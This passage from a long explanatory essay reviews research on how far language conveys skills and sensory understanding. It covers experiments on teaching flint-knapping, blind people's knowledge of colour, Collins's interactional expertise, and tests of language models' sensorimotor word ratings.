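- Basic teaching: the tutor could also slow down, turn to give the pupil a better view, and move the pupil's hands into the right grip.
- Gestural teaching: tutor and pupil could also use any gestures they liked.
- Verbal teaching: they could also speak.

In the verbal condition, the tutor could demonstrate, point and adjust the pupil's grip as well as speak, and the pupil had stones to practise on.

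Morgan and colleagues weighed, measured and graded more than 6,000 pieces of flint. The table gives their estimates for the first student in a chain. A flake is usable if it could have served as a cutting tool.

| Measure | Reverse engineering | Imitation or emulation | Basic teaching | Gestural teaching | Verbal teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total quality of flakes | 13.0 | 15.7 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 23.6 |
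| Number of usable flakes | 15.8 | 18.3 | 19.6 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| Share of flakes that were usable | 55% | 58% | 72% | 72% | 73% |
| Usable flakes per minute | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.55 | 2.95 | 3.37 |
| Share of the core used | 44% | 46% | 53% | 51% | 59% |
| Chance that a hit produced a usable flake | 3% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 10% |

Students who could talk with their tutor did best on all six measures. The researchers found hardly any evidence that watching a tutor helped more than seeing only finished flakes. The share of usable flakes rose mainly with basic teaching, in which the tutor could not use gestures or words, and speech added just one percentage point.

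Morgan and colleagues suggest that the blow is too quick for a watcher to see exactly where it lands and at what angle. A tutor who can speak can use a term such as "platform angle" for the angle at the edge of the core. The pupil then knows what to look at and has a name for it when teaching someone else.

The advantage did not last, and by the fifth student in a chain, performance was similar in every condition. In the verbal condition, later tutors said less, and more of what they said was wrong. Correct advice about the angle soon disappeared, while correct advice about striking near the edge lasted longer. Morgan and colleagues attribute the decline to the five-minute lessons, since people normally take years to learn to work flint well. They also accept that the conditions might have converged if students had been given much more time.

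Every student had stones to practise on, so the experiment compared practice with words to practice with less help. It is good evidence that words help people who are already handling the stones, but it doesn't show how well words would work by themselves.

### Speech without gesture

Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, added the missing condition, speech without gesture. A skilled tutor gave five-minute lessons in the same craft, using only gesture with 27 students, only speech with 23, and both with 11. Another 10 students had no lesson. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to make flakes.

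Students taught only by speech made an average of 3.3 usable flakes, compared with 5.8 for those taught only by gesture, 5.6 for those taught by both and 4.3 for those who had no lesson. The length of sharp edge, the quality of the flakes and the share that were usable followed a similar pattern. On all four measures, the speech group did significantly worse than the other two taught groups and no better than the students who had no lesson. Yet the speech group gave higher ratings than the students without a lesson on two of three questions about how useful the teaching had been.

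Adding speech to gesture made no significant difference, and Cataldo and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from gesture. But only 11 students had both, and they averaged higher than the gesture-only group on three of the four measures, including flake quality (3.8 compared with 3.0). A larger group might have shown a benefit from speech.

The two teams also describe the earlier experiment differently. Cataldo and colleagues write that verbal teaching was not significantly better than gestural teaching on any of Morgan's six measures, while Morgan and colleagues report strong evidence across the measures that it was better. Both could be right if verbal teaching had a small advantage on each measure that became clear only when the researchers considered the measures together.

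The speech group probably failed to learn exactly where to strike and at what angle. A tutor can show this by pointing or tilting a hand, because gestures, unlike prepositions, can vary by small amounts. Premise 4 is right that the students needed this information in order to act, but they could have got it by watching someone else's hands, so doing the task themselves wasn't the only way to learn it.

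### Building from spoken instructions

Spoken instructions work much better when the listener already has the manual skill. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, had pairs of students build ten models, each from six to eight large Lego bricks. One student, the director, had a finished model and told the other, the builder, how to copy it. In 14 pairs the director could see the builder's bricks, and in another 14 a low screen hid them.

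Pairs averaged 90 seconds and 213 words per model when the director could see the bricks, and 194 seconds and 450 words when the screen hid them. But they were accurate either way. Only 12 of the 280 models had an error, each a single misplaced brick.

When the director could see the bricks, builders could answer by holding a brick above the spot where they thought it belonged, and the director would approve it or change the instruction mid-sentence. Behind the screen, builders had to say what they had done. On one model that Clark and Krych timed closely, pairs with the screen spent 21 per cent of their time checking, compared with 5 per cent for pairs without it. Whether they could see each other's faces made no measurable difference.

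Another ten directors recorded their instructions on tape for builders who would hear them later. The builders could stop and rewind as often as they liked, yet 39 per cent of their models were wrong, compared with 5 per cent for the pairs who had talked across the screen. One builder got all ten models wrong. Clark and Krych gave the same tape to another person, who got nine wrong, so most of the errors came from the instructions.

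An account given to nobody in particular is therefore a poor guide to what speech can convey. The pairs behind the screen could use only words to place the bricks, but the builder could ask which yellow brick the director meant. They took about twice as long as pairs in which both people could see the bricks, but they nearly always succeeded.

Lego is also unusually easy to talk about. The bricks come in a few colours and sizes and fit together only at the studs, so an instruction to move a brick "one notch" towards the builder is exact. A flint core has no such fixed positions to refer to. The builders also already knew how to press two bricks together, whereas the students in the flint experiments had to learn how to strike the stone.

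### A code for weight

Gestures usually convey weight and force less well than size and shape, but people can agree on a code. In *When Height Carries Weight*, Schmitz, Vesper and colleagues (2018) asked pairs to balance a scale by each placing a tube on it. The tubes looked identical but weighed 70, 170 or 270 g. In half of the trials, only one partner knew the right weight. The partners could not talk or gesture, so the one who knew could communicate the weight only by reaching for a tube and taking hold of it.

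In the first experiment, 11 of the 12 participants signalled weight by where they held the tube, taking light ones near the top and heavy ones near the bottom. The uninformed partner chose the matching tube 92 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. People who handled the tubes alone held them all at about the same height, so the participants were varying their grip to inform their partner.

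Schmitz and colleagues then put coloured stripes on the tubes. No pair used the colours to stand for weights, and most continued to use height. In the last experiment, the tubes had one dot near the bottom, two in the middle and three near the top. Seven of the 12 participants now held heavy tubes at the top, by the three dots, reversing the earlier pattern. Five of them said they were using the number of dots. People relied less on the older signal once they had symbols with an obvious order, although 12 participants are too few to be sure. The code with dots was no more accurate, with partners matching the weight 81 per cent of the time.

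Each signal identified one of three weights, which is about 1.6 bits of information. If talking had been allowed, the word "heavy" would have conveyed the same information. To lift the tube smoothly, the partner also had to know from experience how much force a heavy tube needs, and the position of the other person's hand did not convey that.

### Steps that experts leave out

A cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation in which a surgeon makes an opening in the front of the neck and inserts a breathing tube. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), Sullivan and colleagues filmed three expert surgeons teaching it. They compared transcripts of the lessons with a full list of steps they had compiled with three other surgeons. On average, the experts left out 14 of the 27 actions, 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge and most of the five decisions.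 They explained how to carry out fewer than four of the actions.

The researchers worked from transcripts, so they would have counted a step as missing if a surgeon showed it without mentioning it. But the surgeons could have mentioned more. When they described the operation unprompted in an interview, they covered 20 of the 46 steps. The interviewer then used cognitive task analysis, a method of questioning experts in detail about what they do and how they decide, and the surgeons' total rose to 31. Each expert still missed about a third of the list. Those steps can be put into words too, since the list describes them.

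Learners seem to benefit when a teacher includes the extra steps. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011), 26 medical students and junior surgeons learned the same operation. They all had a lecture, a demonstration and guided practice on a model. For 12 learners, the lecture and a checklist to use during practice were based on detailed interviews with six experts. Surgeons who did not know which lesson each learner had attended gave these 12 an average score of 17.75 out of 19, and the other 14 an average of 15.14.

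The two groups had different instructors, which could explain some of the gap. But *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis that also found a large benefit from teaching based on such interviews, about 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner taught this way would score higher than roughly 80 per cent of those taught in other ways.

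To operate, a learner needed much of what the surgeons left out. The surgeons left it out because they hadn't thought to mention it, and careful questions recovered a good part of it. This counts against premise 4 if the premise means that the knowledge needed to perform a skill can't be put into words.

### Watching and confidence

Learners may not notice that anything is missing. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, ran six experiments with 2,225 people, and in most of them people watched a short video of a skill either once or 20 times. Three of the experiments compared how well people expected to do with how well people actually did:

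| Task | Expected, 1 viewing | Expected, 20 viewings | Actual, 1 viewing | Actual, 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart (points out of 100) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalk (rated from 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze with reversed controls (% correct) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

Repeated viewing consistently raised people's expectations but made no significant difference to their performance. In an experiment on pulling a tablecloth from under dishes, people rated their chances at 3.1 out of 7 after seeing the trick once and 3.9 after seeing it 20 times. Reading had less effect on confidence. People who had written instructions in front of them for five seconds rated their chances at 3.0, and those who had them for a minute gave a rating of 3.1.

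In the last experiment, museum visitors watched a video of someone juggling three bowling pins 20 times. Some then wrote an explanation of how the juggler did it, others read the dimensions and weight of the pins, and the rest held the pins for a minute without juggling them. Only those who held the pins lowered their rating of how much they had learned from the video, from 3.1 to 2.2 out of 7.

The people who read that each pin weighed 1.6 kg knew its weight more exactly than those who held one, but they may not have known what 1.6 kg would feel like in the hand. Reading that a pin weighs about as much as a large bottle of water might have helped them, but nobody tested this. Kardas and O'Brien do suggest that reading about how an action feels might make people less overconfident.

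These experiments measured only a first attempt, and people who had watched 20 times might have improved faster once they started practising. The video was also the same each time. In the dart experiment it showed one perfect throw, so people never saw a miss or how anyone corrected it.

### What practice supplies

Morgan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on making handaxes, in which pupils who had heard spoken instructions copied their instructor's technique more accurately than pupils who had not. But they lacked the skill to carry it out effectively and still needed practice.

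Practice lets people learn from their own errors. People who throw a dart feel the throw, see where the dart lands and can adjust the next throw, while people who watch a video see where the dart lands but have no throw of their own to adjust. These adjustments can be quick, and in the lifting experiments a single error was often enough.

Richard Held and Alan Hein's experiment on kittens, published in 1963, is the classic evidence that an animal needs to see the results of its own movements. The kittens were kept in the dark except for a few hours a day, which they spent in pairs on a kind of carousel inside a striped drum. One kitten walked around in a harness while the other rode in a small basket that moved whenever the first did, so both saw much the same stripes. The walkers learned to stretch out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a surface, and to avoid an apparent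 drop. The riders did neither reliably, though they caught up after about two days of moving around freely in the light.

The riders may have stopped paying attention to a view they couldn't affect. Even if Held and Hein were right about the cause, the kittens lacked experience of moving by sight, which is more basic than a knapper's technique. A student who picks up a hammerstone can use the instruction "strike nearer the edge" because they have been guiding their hands by sight since infancy. The experiment therefore supports premise 4 better for an animal without that experience than for an adult learning one more skill.

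Practice also lets people fit a skill to their own strength and size. A tall man and a ten-year-old who are told to "hit it harder" need to make different efforts, and a figure in newtons would help neither of them unless they had practised with a gauge. People have to adjust again when they grow, get tired or switch to a heavier hammer. The people who tapped through prisms also had to practise.

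A teacher can't pass on this part of the skill because she doesn't have it. Suppose an expert could write down every signal her brain sends to her muscles when she strikes a flake. The account would be perfect for her own arm, but a pupil with a longer or weaker arm would need different signals, so it would fail even if the pupil received all of it. Premise 4 is true here, since doing requires something the account doesn't include. But premises 2 and 3 don't explain why, because finer words and a faster channel would make no difference.

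Then there is timing. Suppose a dart player's hand moves at 6 metres per second along an arc with a radius of 40 cm, and the board is 2.37 metres away, as it was for Kardas and O'Brien's volunteers. The direction of the hand changes throughout the throw, so the dart goes higher or lower depending on when the fingers let go. Ignoring smaller effects:

shift on the board ≈ distance × hand speed × timing error ÷ radius of the arc

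If the player lets go a thousandth of a second late, the shift is 2.37 × 6 × 0.001 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.036 metres (3.6 cm). Saying "now" would take a coach more than a hundred times as long as that delay, so the player has to find the right moment by throwing. But the coach can tell the player to move the hand in a straighter line, which makes the exact moment matter less.

### Words as a guide to practice

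The coach's advice changes what the player practises, though it doesn't replace practice. *How Language Programs the Mind* (Lupyan and Bergen, 2015) makes a general case for this role of language, starting with a school in southern Thailand where macaques learn to pick coconuts. A trainer first has to coax a monkey to touch a coconut, then reward it for each small step towards spinning the coconut off its stalk. Elementary training takes three to six months. A trainer could tell a person the goal in a few seconds, although Lupyan and Bergen admit that people will never climb as well as the monkeys.

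Lupyan and Bergen think words remain useful even for learning to play the violin or fly a plane. A teacher can say "do that once more" to choose the pupil's next experience, "look at what I am doing right now" to direct the pupil's attention, and "no, not quite so hard" to correct an error.

When a teacher says "not quite so hard", the pupil can act on it because she remembers how hard she just pressed. Someone who only overheard the remark would not know how hard to press. The pupil's last attempt is what engineers call side information, and the teacher has to add only a direction and a rough amount. If each correction halved her error, five corrections would reduce an error of 10 newtons to about 0.3 newtons, without either of them ever putting a number on the force.

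There is good evidence that words direct attention. Adults find it trivial to press one button when two pictures are the same and another when they are different if experimenters tell them the rule, but many never discover it by trial and error. They see the same pictures and get plenty of practice, but they don't know what to look for. The students who watched a tutor strike flint may have had the same problem, since nobody could tell them to look at the angle.

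Doctors who teach endoscopy, the examination of the gut with a camera on a flexible tube, talk to their trainees in much this way. *A classification of the verbal methods currently used to teach endoscopy* reports 384 teaching moments in 33 examinations, an average of nearly 12 each, including tips, feedback and instructions about movement. The average was about 13 in a trainee's first month and eight later on, though the difference could be due to chance.

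Such remarks depend on a different kind of timing. "Not quite so hard" helps a pupil who has just pressed too hard, but is almost useless on a tape she plays before her first attempt. The teacher has to be watching, but doesn't need to be able to perform the skill. Pat, the ski instructor who can't do the stunts he teaches, can see that a student took off too late and tell her so. She then has to try again to find out how much earlier to jump.

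## What people come to understand through language alone

A pupil who hears "not quite so hard" can compare the words with the blow she has just struck, but someone blind from birth has no such experience to compare with the word "red". If language conveys only part of human understanding, as the argument concludes, people who know a subject mainly from talk should be missing the rest.

John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour, and that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might think "yellow" was a texture.

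### "Look", "see" and "red"

*Language and Experience* (1985), by the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, describes a blind girl, Kelli, for whom looking meant exploring with her hands. When they told her to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, whereas blindfolded sighted children tipped their faces upwards. When they told her to touch something but not look at it, she tapped it. When they said she could look, she felt it all over.

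She also knew that other people use their eyes. At four, she understood that colour belongs to physical objects and that only eyes can detect it. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) reports that she could say her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. She had not made Locke's mistake, although nobody could show her a colour.

Blind adults know a good deal about sight and color. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults give almost identical judgements of how close words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning. Many blind adults can also say that red is closer to orange than to green, an example given in *Consensus Paper*. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age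 share the common impression that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people.

Blind people may not use colour to group objects, even when they can name the objects' colours. In a study described in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables but ignored colour when sorting them.

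### What blind people know about animals

Kim and colleagues asked 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults to sort 30 common animals, named in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. The researchers calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' figures. They also measured how codable each feature was by applying Simpson's index to sighted people's descriptions of their piles.

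| Feature | Codability | Blind group with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

The last three columns are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about the colour of animals, and they hardly agreed with one another about it either. If they had learned what animals look like by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour, because it is the easiest of the three features to describe.

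Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird, and that birds have wings and feathers, can work out much of what an ostrich looks like. Colour is harder to infer. Polar bears, swans and sheep are different kinds of animal but all white, so a blind person has to learn the colour of each separately.

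The mistakes fit this account. Most land mammals have fur, and 30 per cent of blind participants said that elephants do, while 50 per cent said that hippos do. When asked whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich was the odd one out in shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, but most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference worked better than looking for sharks, which have scales too fine to see easily. Fifty-five per cent of blind participants said that sharks have scales, compared with 20 per cent of a sighted group.

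Blind people also reason about how man-made things look. For *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups expected a fairy-tale book to have more colours than an instruction manual, and fruit sweets to have more than painkillers. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and "colors grab a kid's attention".

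Isolated facts about colour seem harder to learn from language alone. Hauptman and colleagues cite earlier work in which all the sighted participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, but only half of the blind participants did.

This finding doesn't show that descriptions teach badly, because people may seldom describe animals' colours. Sighted speakers have little reason to tell one another that polar bears are white. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk about animals' colours less than their shapes, but Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful*, replied that what sighted people say doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If so, the colours are like the steps that surgeons left out of their lessons, which were easy to state once somebody thought to.

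Touch may explain some of the agreement about shape. A blind person has felt round things, so "round" can mean to them much of what it means to anyone else, whereas "white" is connected only to other words. Locke drew this distinction, and Kim and colleagues accept that they can't rule out touch as an explanation. A toy elephant would also teach a blind child a lot about the shape of a real one. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but just as often for objects that people do handle.

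### Helen Keller at the pump

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. *The Story of My Life* (1903) gives touch a much larger part in how she learned about the world than people often do when they cite her as an example of learning through words. When Keller was six, her teacher, Anne Sullivan, had been spelling words into her hand for about a month. Keller could copy the letters but didn't realise that they were names, and she kept confusing "mug" with "water". Sullivan took her to the pump, let cold water run over one of her hands and spelled "water" into the other. Keller then understood that the letters meant the cool thing she was feeling.

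Helen Keller did not understand the word "water" spelled into her hand until she felt water at the same moment. She had also been able to see and hear for her first year and a half, and she remembered still making a sound for "water" after her illness. Later she learned about many things she could never touch, and she earned a college degree using raised print and Anne Sullivan's spelling. Her case shows how much people can learn from words after they have learned some things by touch, but it doesn't show what they could learn from words without touch.

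### Passing as an expert

Harry Collins thinks a person can fully understand a practice by learning to talk about it. He calls this interactional expertise, and first described it at length in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004).

The term came from Collins's years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of a 2000 argument in which Collins raised a serious question about a machine he could not have built. He was arguing with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the necessary noise level, and that the extra length would provide the remaining improvement. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of increasing the light inside the detector that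 the large version would need. It had not. Collins then asked whether some noise might depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish, but he regarded such noise as a technical nuisance, not a fundamental problem.

Collins and Evans use "understanding" to mean what a person can show in conversation. They agree that nobody learns to ride a bicycle by talking about it, so they accept something like premise 4, that description leaves out what doing requires. But they propose that someone who has only talked about a practice could in principle do as well as a practitioner on any language-only test. They also think such a person's technical judgements can be as good as a practitioner's.

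Researchers have used a version of Alan Turing's imitation game to test whether people can come to understand an experience through language alone. A judge puts written questions to two hidden people, one who has the experience and one who is pretending to have it, and tries to tell which is which. In one of the first experiments, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and judges could not tell them from people who had it. This result would be expected if language is enough, since colour-blind people grow up hearing everyone else talk about colour.

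Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) describes the same result. People without perfect pitch, who seldom hear others talk about having it, did much worse when they pretended to have it.

A simple way to score the game is:

score = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all judgements, including "don't know"

A score of 1 means the judges always found the pretender, and 0 means they did no better than chance. In 2006, *Nature* reported a test of Collins himself. Nine gravitational-wave researchers read his answers to seven questions alongside a physicist's. Seven of the researchers couldn't decide and two took Collins for the physicist, so the score was (0 − 2) ÷ 9, or −0.22. The conditions helped him, because the questions included no mathematics and the organisers edited out signs of personal style.

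Collins and Evans began testing blind people in 2007, expecting to find where their hypothesis failed, and were surprised when they didn't. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) explain that blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind because blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while most sighted people have little contact with blind people. But some participants played several roles, and the analysis treated their results as independent. The judges also wrote their own questions, so some pretenders may have faced easier ones than others.

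A deeper problem with using these games to test the argument's conclusion is that a game played in words can't detect an understanding that never shows in words. For example, Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, could probably have passed as someone who had seen red.

Decisions about real projects are a better test, because a bad decision has consequences outside the conversation. Collins points to technical managers, who direct specialists without doing the specialists' work. They usually have some related training, though, and talking with specialists isn't always enough. In *Interactional Imogen* (2020), Collins admits that he failed to understand the theory of amorphous semiconductors despite spending time among the people who worked on it.

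### The bodies of the people who talk

Colour-blind people can see light, shade and usually many colours, so they have plenty of visual experience to connect with what they hear. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Evan Selinger raised a broader version of this objection against Collins.

The dispute between Collins and Dreyfus and Selinger centred on Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and had never used her hands, but she spoke fluently. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat cited her against Dreyfus's claim that computers need bodies to be intelligent, and Collins took Lenat's side. Dreyfus and Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and that she could feel movement and the pull of gravity. Selinger added that people can extrapolate from one bodily activity to another.

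Collins answered that this argument does not support Dreyfus's belief that a sports coach must have played the sport well, because a coach who never played also has a body with a front and a back. And if people could extrapolate without limit, anyone who could do one thing would understand everything. Collins also distinguished what a community needs from what an individual needs. A society whose members could not bend their knees might never have a word for "chair", but one person with stiff knees can learn the word from people who sit.

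Collins now accepts that a learner may also need a basic body with human senses. Madeleine inherited a human brain, which evolved in creatures with human bodies. He thinks nobody has yet shown that such a body is needed, or said how much of one would be enough.

Collins argues persuasively that people can understand a particular practice without taking part in it. But his opponents are right that none of these people learned from language alone. Sacks's own account of Madeleine also supports premise 4. Her hands could feel, but she thought of them as useless lumps. A lifetime of fluent conversation had not taught her to pick things up. Sacks asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach, and one day she grew impatient and grabbed a bagel. She later modeled heads in clay. Collins and Evans warn against relying on the case, however, because Sacks was writing for a different purpose.

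### Thinking without language

Collins treats conversation as the test of understanding. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) that people can think without language.

Some of the evidence comes from brain scans. Researchers first find a person's language areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, by comparing brain activity while the person reads or hears sentences with activity during something similar but meaningless, such as lists of invented words. These areas respond to speech, writing and signing, but are largely inactive when people do mathematics, reason logically, read computer code or think about what someone else believes.

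Some people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, can barely produce or understand sentences but can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and find their way around. Other people speak fluently but have trouble reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that adults don't need language for any of the kinds of thinking that researchers have tested.

Some researchers argue that languages are well designed for communication. Common words tend to be short, and ambiguous words save effort because listeners can use context to work out what the speaker means. Words for relatives balance being easy to learn with being informative. For example, "grandmother" doesn't specify which side of the family she is on, but a speaker can add "maternal" when it matters.

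On this view, language plays no part in thinking itself, although people may have learned much of what they think about through it. Fedorenko and colleagues call it a powerful tool for passing on culture. The conclusion of the mug argument would then be true but less interesting than it sounds, because a sentence is only a message and the listener has to do the understanding.

### Words as other people's discoveries

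In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) reply that separate brain areas for language and thought don't show that thought is independent of language, because language could help to form an ability that later works without it.

Both sides cite deaf children who grow up without a sign language. Lupyan and colleagues stress that these children struggle to reason about space and about other people's beliefs. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that the deprivation does harm, but point out that the children can still learn mathematics and reason about relations. Lupyan and colleagues also cite patients with aphasia who do badly on nonverbal reasoning tests, or who have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Fedorenko and colleagues respond that brain damage often affects neighbouring areas as well. The patients who still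 reason well are strong evidence that an adult can reason without language, but they had language while they were growing up.

Lupyan and his colleagues see a vocabulary as a store of abstractions that many people have built up over generations. Almost any child can learn number words, though very few people could invent them. People who never learn them struggle with exact quantities, even in a society where everyone else can count.

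A number word is useful because it leaves so much out. Suppose there are nine mugs on a table. In the earlier calculation, describing one mug's position and orientation took about 48 bits, so describing all nine would take about 432. If every number of mugs from 1 to 16 was equally likely, the word "nine" carries 4 bits, less than 1 per cent as much. It leaves out where the mugs are and which way their handles point, but a host with eight guests needs only the number. The same word is just as useful for counting chairs or days.

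Fedorenko and colleagues agree that people can compress what they see into symbols, but note that these don't have to be words. The numeral "9" works as well, and mathematics doesn't engage the brain's language areas. This is a good reply to the claim that people calculate in words, but it doesn't explain how children first get the idea of exact number, which they usually do by learning to count aloud.

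If Lupyan and his co-authors are right, some of what words carry is not in any one person's perception. The phrase "only part" is then misleading, because the argument about the mug treats language as a poor copy of what people already perceive. Their view may also help explain why there are so few words for grip. Speakers have always had hands, so they have had little need to tell one another how a grip tightens on a slipping mug.

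### Why "share" has no agreed measure

Neither side puts a figure on how much of human understanding comes through language. Measured in bits, the word "nine" carries less than 1 per cent of the information in the scene, although it may be all the host wants to know. Collins's test suggests a share close to 100 per cent for gravitational-wave physics, but only because it counts what people can say.

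In Kim and colleagues' study, how closely blind and sighted people agreed about animals' shapes depended on the measure. When participants sorted animals into piles by shape, the two groups' sorting had 66 per cent of its variation in common. When they had to pick the animal with the most different shape out of three, blind people gave the usual sighted answer 55 per cent of the time and sighted people 74 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. These figures don't isolate what people learned from language, because the blind participants had also learned from touch.

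Language and direct experience also overlap as sources of knowledge. A sighted child can learn that elephants have trunks by seeing one or by hearing about one. If either would have been enough, giving each full credit makes the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. In other cases, both are necessary. Keller needed both the spelling and the water, so their contributions can't be separated, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height.

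## What language models and robots show

Blind people, Helen Keller and Harry Collins all had bodies, so it is hard to know how much of what they understood came from language alone. A language model trained only on text has no bodily experience. Whatever it gets right about colour, touch or movement comes from words, or from the people who corrected its answers during training. LeCun's comparison with a four-year-old was about how much data a model receives. Researchers have also tested what models learn from that data, by questioning them about the senses and by connecting them to robots.

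### Asking models about the senses

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and models rate about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two earlier collections, for which more than 4,000 people rated the words. Seven questions were not about any particular sense, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six asked how much people experience something through each sense, including sensations from inside the body, and five how much they experience it through actions of the hands, feet, mouth, head or torso.

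In 2023 the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same questions. ChatGPT kept replying that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

People's own ratings vary, so a fair test is whether a model agrees with a person about as well as another person does. The table counts the questions on which the researchers found no sign that the model agreed less:

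| Type of question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not about a sense (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parts of the body (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the models did worse on the senses than on the general questions, and GPT-4 did worst on parts of the body. But for touch, sight and the use of the hands, GPT-4 agreed with individual people better than they agreed with one another. A model that gives something like the average opinion will be closer to most people than a randomly chosen person is, so this result doesn't mean GPT-4 knows more about hands than people do.

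GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text. The match with people improved most on questions closely related to sight, both from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and, less strongly, from PaLM to Gemini. The newer models probably differed in other ways too. Xu and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that handles only text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images may matter less than the comparison suggests.

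They offer two explanations for the poor results on parts of the body. People may seldom describe their movements, or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body. If the first explanation is right, the information is missing from text only because people rarely write it down, just as sighted people rarely mention the colour of polar bears.

A model could also score perfectly on this test without any information about how to hold things. To rate "mug" correctly, it needs only the information that people use their hands a lot with mugs.

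### Predicting the senses from word patterns

Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings from native Mandarin speakers for the same six senses and five parts of the body, from 0 to 5. They then tried to predict the ratings from word embeddings, a much simpler method than a large language model. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to appear near one another. These came from Chinese web pages and news, with no images.

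For each sense or part of the body, the researchers fitted a formula to nine-tenths of the words and used it to predict the ratings of the rest. The correlation between predicted and real ratings averaged 0.62, and ranged from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. Their example of "breakfast" shows typical errors:

| How much people experience breakfast through | People's rating | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
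| Taste | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Smell | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Mouth and throat | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Sight | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Touch | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Legs and feet | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The formula recognised that breakfast involves the mouth more than the feet, but it underestimated the strongest experiences.

The low figure for taste doesn't prove that text contains little about taste. More than 80 per cent of the words scored below 1 for taste, and the same was true of smell, because most words have nothing to do with either. That left little order among the words to predict.

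### Missing from the text, or not yet learned from it?

Chen and colleagues needed people's ratings to find the pattern in the embeddings. A model may similarly contain the relevant information but fail to turn it into accurate ratings. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* They measured how closely the similarities between words in the model's ratings matched those in people's ratings. The model scored 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match. After extra training on people's ratings of 2,358 words, it scored 0.72 on 1,572 other words.

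The extra training included no ratings of the words in the test, so the model must already have learned a good deal about those words. The training taught it to use that knowledge when giving ratings. After training on Dutch ratings of the senses alone, the model also came closer to English speakers' ratings for parts of the body, which it had not practised, though its score was still only 0.35. Training on questions and answers about the senses helped much less with ratings, so the model had not gained a better grasp of the senses that it could use for any task.

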